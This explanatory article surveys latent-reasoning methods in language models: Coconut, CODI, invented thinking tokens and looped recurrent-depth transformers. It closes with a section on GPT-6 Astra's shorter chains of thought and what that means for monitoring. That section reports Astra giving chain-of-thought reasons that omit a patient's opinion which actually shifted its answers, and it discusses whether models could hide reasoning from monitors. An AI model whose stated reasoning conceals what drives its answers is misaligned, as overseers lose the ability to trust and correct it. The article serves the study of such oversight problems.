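Coconut lost to written steps on GSM8K by nearly 9 points, though it answered in about a third of the time. It still achieved two-thirds of the gain from written steps:

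(34.1 − 16.5) / (42.9 − 16.5) = 17.6 / 26.4 ≈ 67%

The version with pause tokens had the same gradual training and the same kind of extra positions, but it did not feed results back to the first layer. It scored 24.1%, so feeding results back added another 10 points. This is some of the cleanest evidence for the computation claim, because those 10 points came from serial computation without words.

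On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues think this is because a written step commits the model to one path, while a thought can keep several open. In one puzzle, when the model went back to words after one thought, it gave 33% probability to its top choice among four possible next categories. When it went back after two thoughts, it gave 87% to a category that followed from a different one of the four. They compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. But versions with pause tokens or nothing in place of the thoughts did almost as well on ProsQA, so the thoughts can't explain most of the advantage.

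The gains were smaller in larger models. Coconut raised the GSM8K score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.0% to 31.7%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter one from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that a model with much more training on language may be harder to switch to latent steps. Research on these methods has stayed small in scale. The largest model in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, has 4 billion parameters.

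### Do the latent steps do any work?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether models need their latent steps. They studied Coconut and a related method, CODI. CODI trains a latent model alongside one that writes out its steps, and pushes the latent model's activations at a key token toward the other model's.

When the researchers cut the latent steps short on the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer, even when the researchers removed every step. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47–98% of them before their answers stopped changing.

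A fair comparison also requires equal training. The immediate-answer version of GPT-2 had never seen a worked solution, while Coconut's training began with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each answer immediately, after latent steps or after written steps. On the logic puzzles, Coconut did no better with latent steps than with immediate answers, and CODI's scores for the two were within 0.4 points of each other. Coconut's 97% on ProsQA therefore seems to come from what the network learned while training on worked solutions, not from search during the latent steps. In 2021, Nye and colleagues found that training on worked solutions brought no such benefit for addition, but they switched their model straight from a scratchpad to immediate answers instead of removing the steps gradually.

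On arithmetic, by contrast, the models did need at least some of their latent steps. With GPT-2, CODI solved 42.2% of the problems, slightly more than the 41.6% solved by the model that wrote out its steps. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, answering immediately scored 30.1%, Coconut 35.7%, CODI 56.0% and written steps 59.4%. The Coconut score may be too low, since other researchers had reported 45.3% for Coconut with the same model. CODI's results show that a small model can get nearly all the benefit of written steps on grade-school arithmetic without writing them, although some of that benefit may again come from the training.

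Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to read the latent steps. They turned each step into a ranking of tokens and searched the top ten for the numbers in a correct solution. In one problem, a woman takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution adds 30 and 40 to get 70. In a Coconut model, these three numbers ranked first at three different latent steps, in that order.

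When they counted numbers in the question as part of a solution, they found a complete solution for 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model. They found one for only 24–36% of wrong answers. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up in 2–8% of cases, so chance explains few of the matches.

A number could appear in the ranking without being part of a calculation, so the researchers changed a number in the question and looked for the matching change in the latent step. For GPT-2 with Coconut, they could confirm a whole solution in 67% of correct answers when all three changes to each step had to work, and in 93% when one was enough. This is good evidence that the latent steps compute intermediate results for the question, but weaker evidence that the answer depends on each result, because the researchers did not change the latent steps themselves.

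So these models mostly did the calculations a person would write down, which is unsurprising because both methods train on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their decoding might fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, since that training would do less to tie the model's reasoning to human steps.

### An invented vocabulary

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to write up to 128 of them, instead of words, before its answer. Unlike dots, these tokens can carry results back to the first layer, because the model chooses each one. Each choice among 64 tokens can carry at most 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64.

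The new tokens start out useless, so the researchers had to force information into them. They placed a written solution before the tokens and blocked the answer from drawing on it directly, so the solution could affect the answer only through what the network stored at the new tokens. Next they trained the model to write the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, they applied reinforcement learning, with another language model grading the responses.

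The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH500. The token counts include the final response.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted for steps | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Written steps, after training | 92.6 | 1,671 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 |
| Gradual removal of written steps | 88.6 | 169 |
| New tokens, before reinforcement learning | 88.0 | 173 |
| New tokens, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 |

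The new tokens came within two points of the accuracy of written steps at about a twelfth of the length. Shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order mattered and they did more than provide extra positions.

It is less clear how much of the result depended on the new tokens. A model whose written steps were gradually removed and not replaced scored 88.6%, slightly more than the model with the new tokens scored before reinforcement learning. As with Coconut on the logic puzzles, much of the benefit may come from training on solutions that the model no longer needs to write.

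The method also relied on words for harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, the model with new tokens scored 24.4% and used an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those could be new tokens, so it wrote an average of more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text. The model trained to write steps scored 25.6% with 9,343 tokens, and the original model scored 23.3%, so the three models' accuracy on this exam barely differed.

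### Running the same layers again

A network can also do more serial computation before each token by using some of its layers more than once. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, a design known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Two layers first turn the text into internal numbers, *e*. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. Each loop combines *e* with the result of the previous loop:

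*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *R* is the four-layer block and *s*₀ is a list of random numbers. Without *e* in every loop, the result would depend too much on that random start. With *r* loops, the text passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, or 132 layers for 32 loops, although the network stores only eight.

The researchers varied the number of loops randomly during training, averaging about 32, so that users could choose the number later. Unlike Coconut, the model needed no special training on worked solutions, though its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that the loops don't lengthen the text, but they still take time. Memory use grows too, because standard software stores separate data for every loop, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes.

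On GSM8K, the model scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32, or 42.1% under looser rules for finding the answer in its response. This gap exaggerates the benefit of looping, because a model that has learned to use many loops will fail with one. A better comparison is with a version that the researchers trained to use the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training each, that version scored 1.8% and the looped model scored 9.0%. The looped model had also used far more computation per token, so the comparison shows that looping helps, but not that it is the best use of that computation.

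These scores come from prompts with eight worked examples, and the model wrote out its steps. Without the examples, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under looser scoring rules. The loops made the model better at writing solutions, so recurrent depth and written steps worked together here, and the experiment doesn't show that either can replace the other.

The loops helped most on tasks that need calculation. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, leveled off after about eight loops, while accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with more. But loops can't supply a missing fact. On elementary science questions, putting a relevant fact in the prompt raised the score from 38.2% to 49.2%.

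The number of loops is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question takes. When Geiping and colleagues let the model stop once its prediction had settled, it used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

### GPT-6 Astra

The debate about latent reasoning moved from small research models to a leading model in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Public discussion has often conflated how much Astra writes with how its network is built.

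OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. With its chain of thought turned off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it must answer immediately with a number and so can't reason in the reply. The card also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the time horizon for such answers may have grown about tenfold. Astra still has clear limits, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* mentions low scores on number puzzles such as sudoku.

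Shorter chains leave out more of the evidence a monitor needs, and most of the gap between the two models closes when their chains are equally long. Length isn't the only problem, though. When a health question included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it still has to write readable reasoning to solve hard tasks.

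OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, repeats the finding that Astra's chains reveal less but doesn't mention the network's design. The claim about recurrent depth comes from the press. The Information reported that part of Astra's network runs in loops, and Kahn (2026) followed with *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

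*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a more precise statement from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This doesn't show whether Astra has loops, because a network that runs 32 layers twice is as deep as one with 64 different layers. But it does mean that Astra is very different from a model that could calculate for thousands of steps before writing a token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* similarly distinguishes current models from designs that carry a hidden state through a whole text, in which the serial computation behind the words could grow with every token.

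Doubling the depth could still matter. The same post on Astra's recurrent architecture cites a rough estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon for immediate answers. At that rate, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, although repeated layers probably help less than new ones. The post also relays Greenblatt's concern that OpenAI might be able to raise the number of loops easily later on. Published models show little sign of a trend toward more loops. Geiping and colleagues' average of 32 remains the highest among the larger models, and a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 uses two.

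Even if Astra uses loops, nobody has shown publicly that they are the reason it writes less. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct, which shortens its chains whatever its design. Pachocki said that the chain of thought is becoming less dependable for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture changes don't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain, but this statement doesn't cover the length of the chains or the quality of immediate answers. OpenAI's November study found that some architecture changes improve immediate answers, so loops could be part of the explanation for Astra, but how much they contribute is unknown.

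### What words still offer

The evidence that a model can reason without words is strongest for short calculations. With GPT-2, CODI roughly matched the accuracy of written steps on grade-school arithmetic, and Coconut gained 10 points from feeding results back alone. No experiment here shows anything close to this for long problems. Coconut used six thoughts, and when Hao and colleagues tried three thoughts per step instead of two, training became unstable and accuracy fell slightly.

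One likely reason is that a written token stores a result exactly. In the crossword problem, the latent step that ranked 40 first also ranked 44 third, and that mixture goes back into the network. If the model writes "40" instead, every later pass receives the same input for 40, however close 44 came. Over hundreds of steps, this rounding could keep small errors from building up. It can also commit the model to a wrong choice, the disadvantage Hao and colleagues hoped to avoid with thoughts that keep several paths open.

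Models can also learn to reason in words from examples. The text they train on is full of worked solutions with the intermediate results in the right order, but it contains no examples of good latent steps. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use continuous thoughts without starting from written solutions, it did worse on GSM8K than a model that answered immediately. Ramji and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to use their new tokens with reinforcement learning alone. It scored 82.0% on MATH500, slightly below the original model's 82.4%.

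Written solutions are also easier to train on. The whole solution is available from the start, so a network can learn to predict all its tokens in parallel. Coconut has to compute each thought before starting the next, which makes long latent chains slow to train. Recurrent depth doesn't need worked solutions, but it also has to repeat its layers one after another. Geiping and colleagues' model still did best on word problems when it wrote out its steps.
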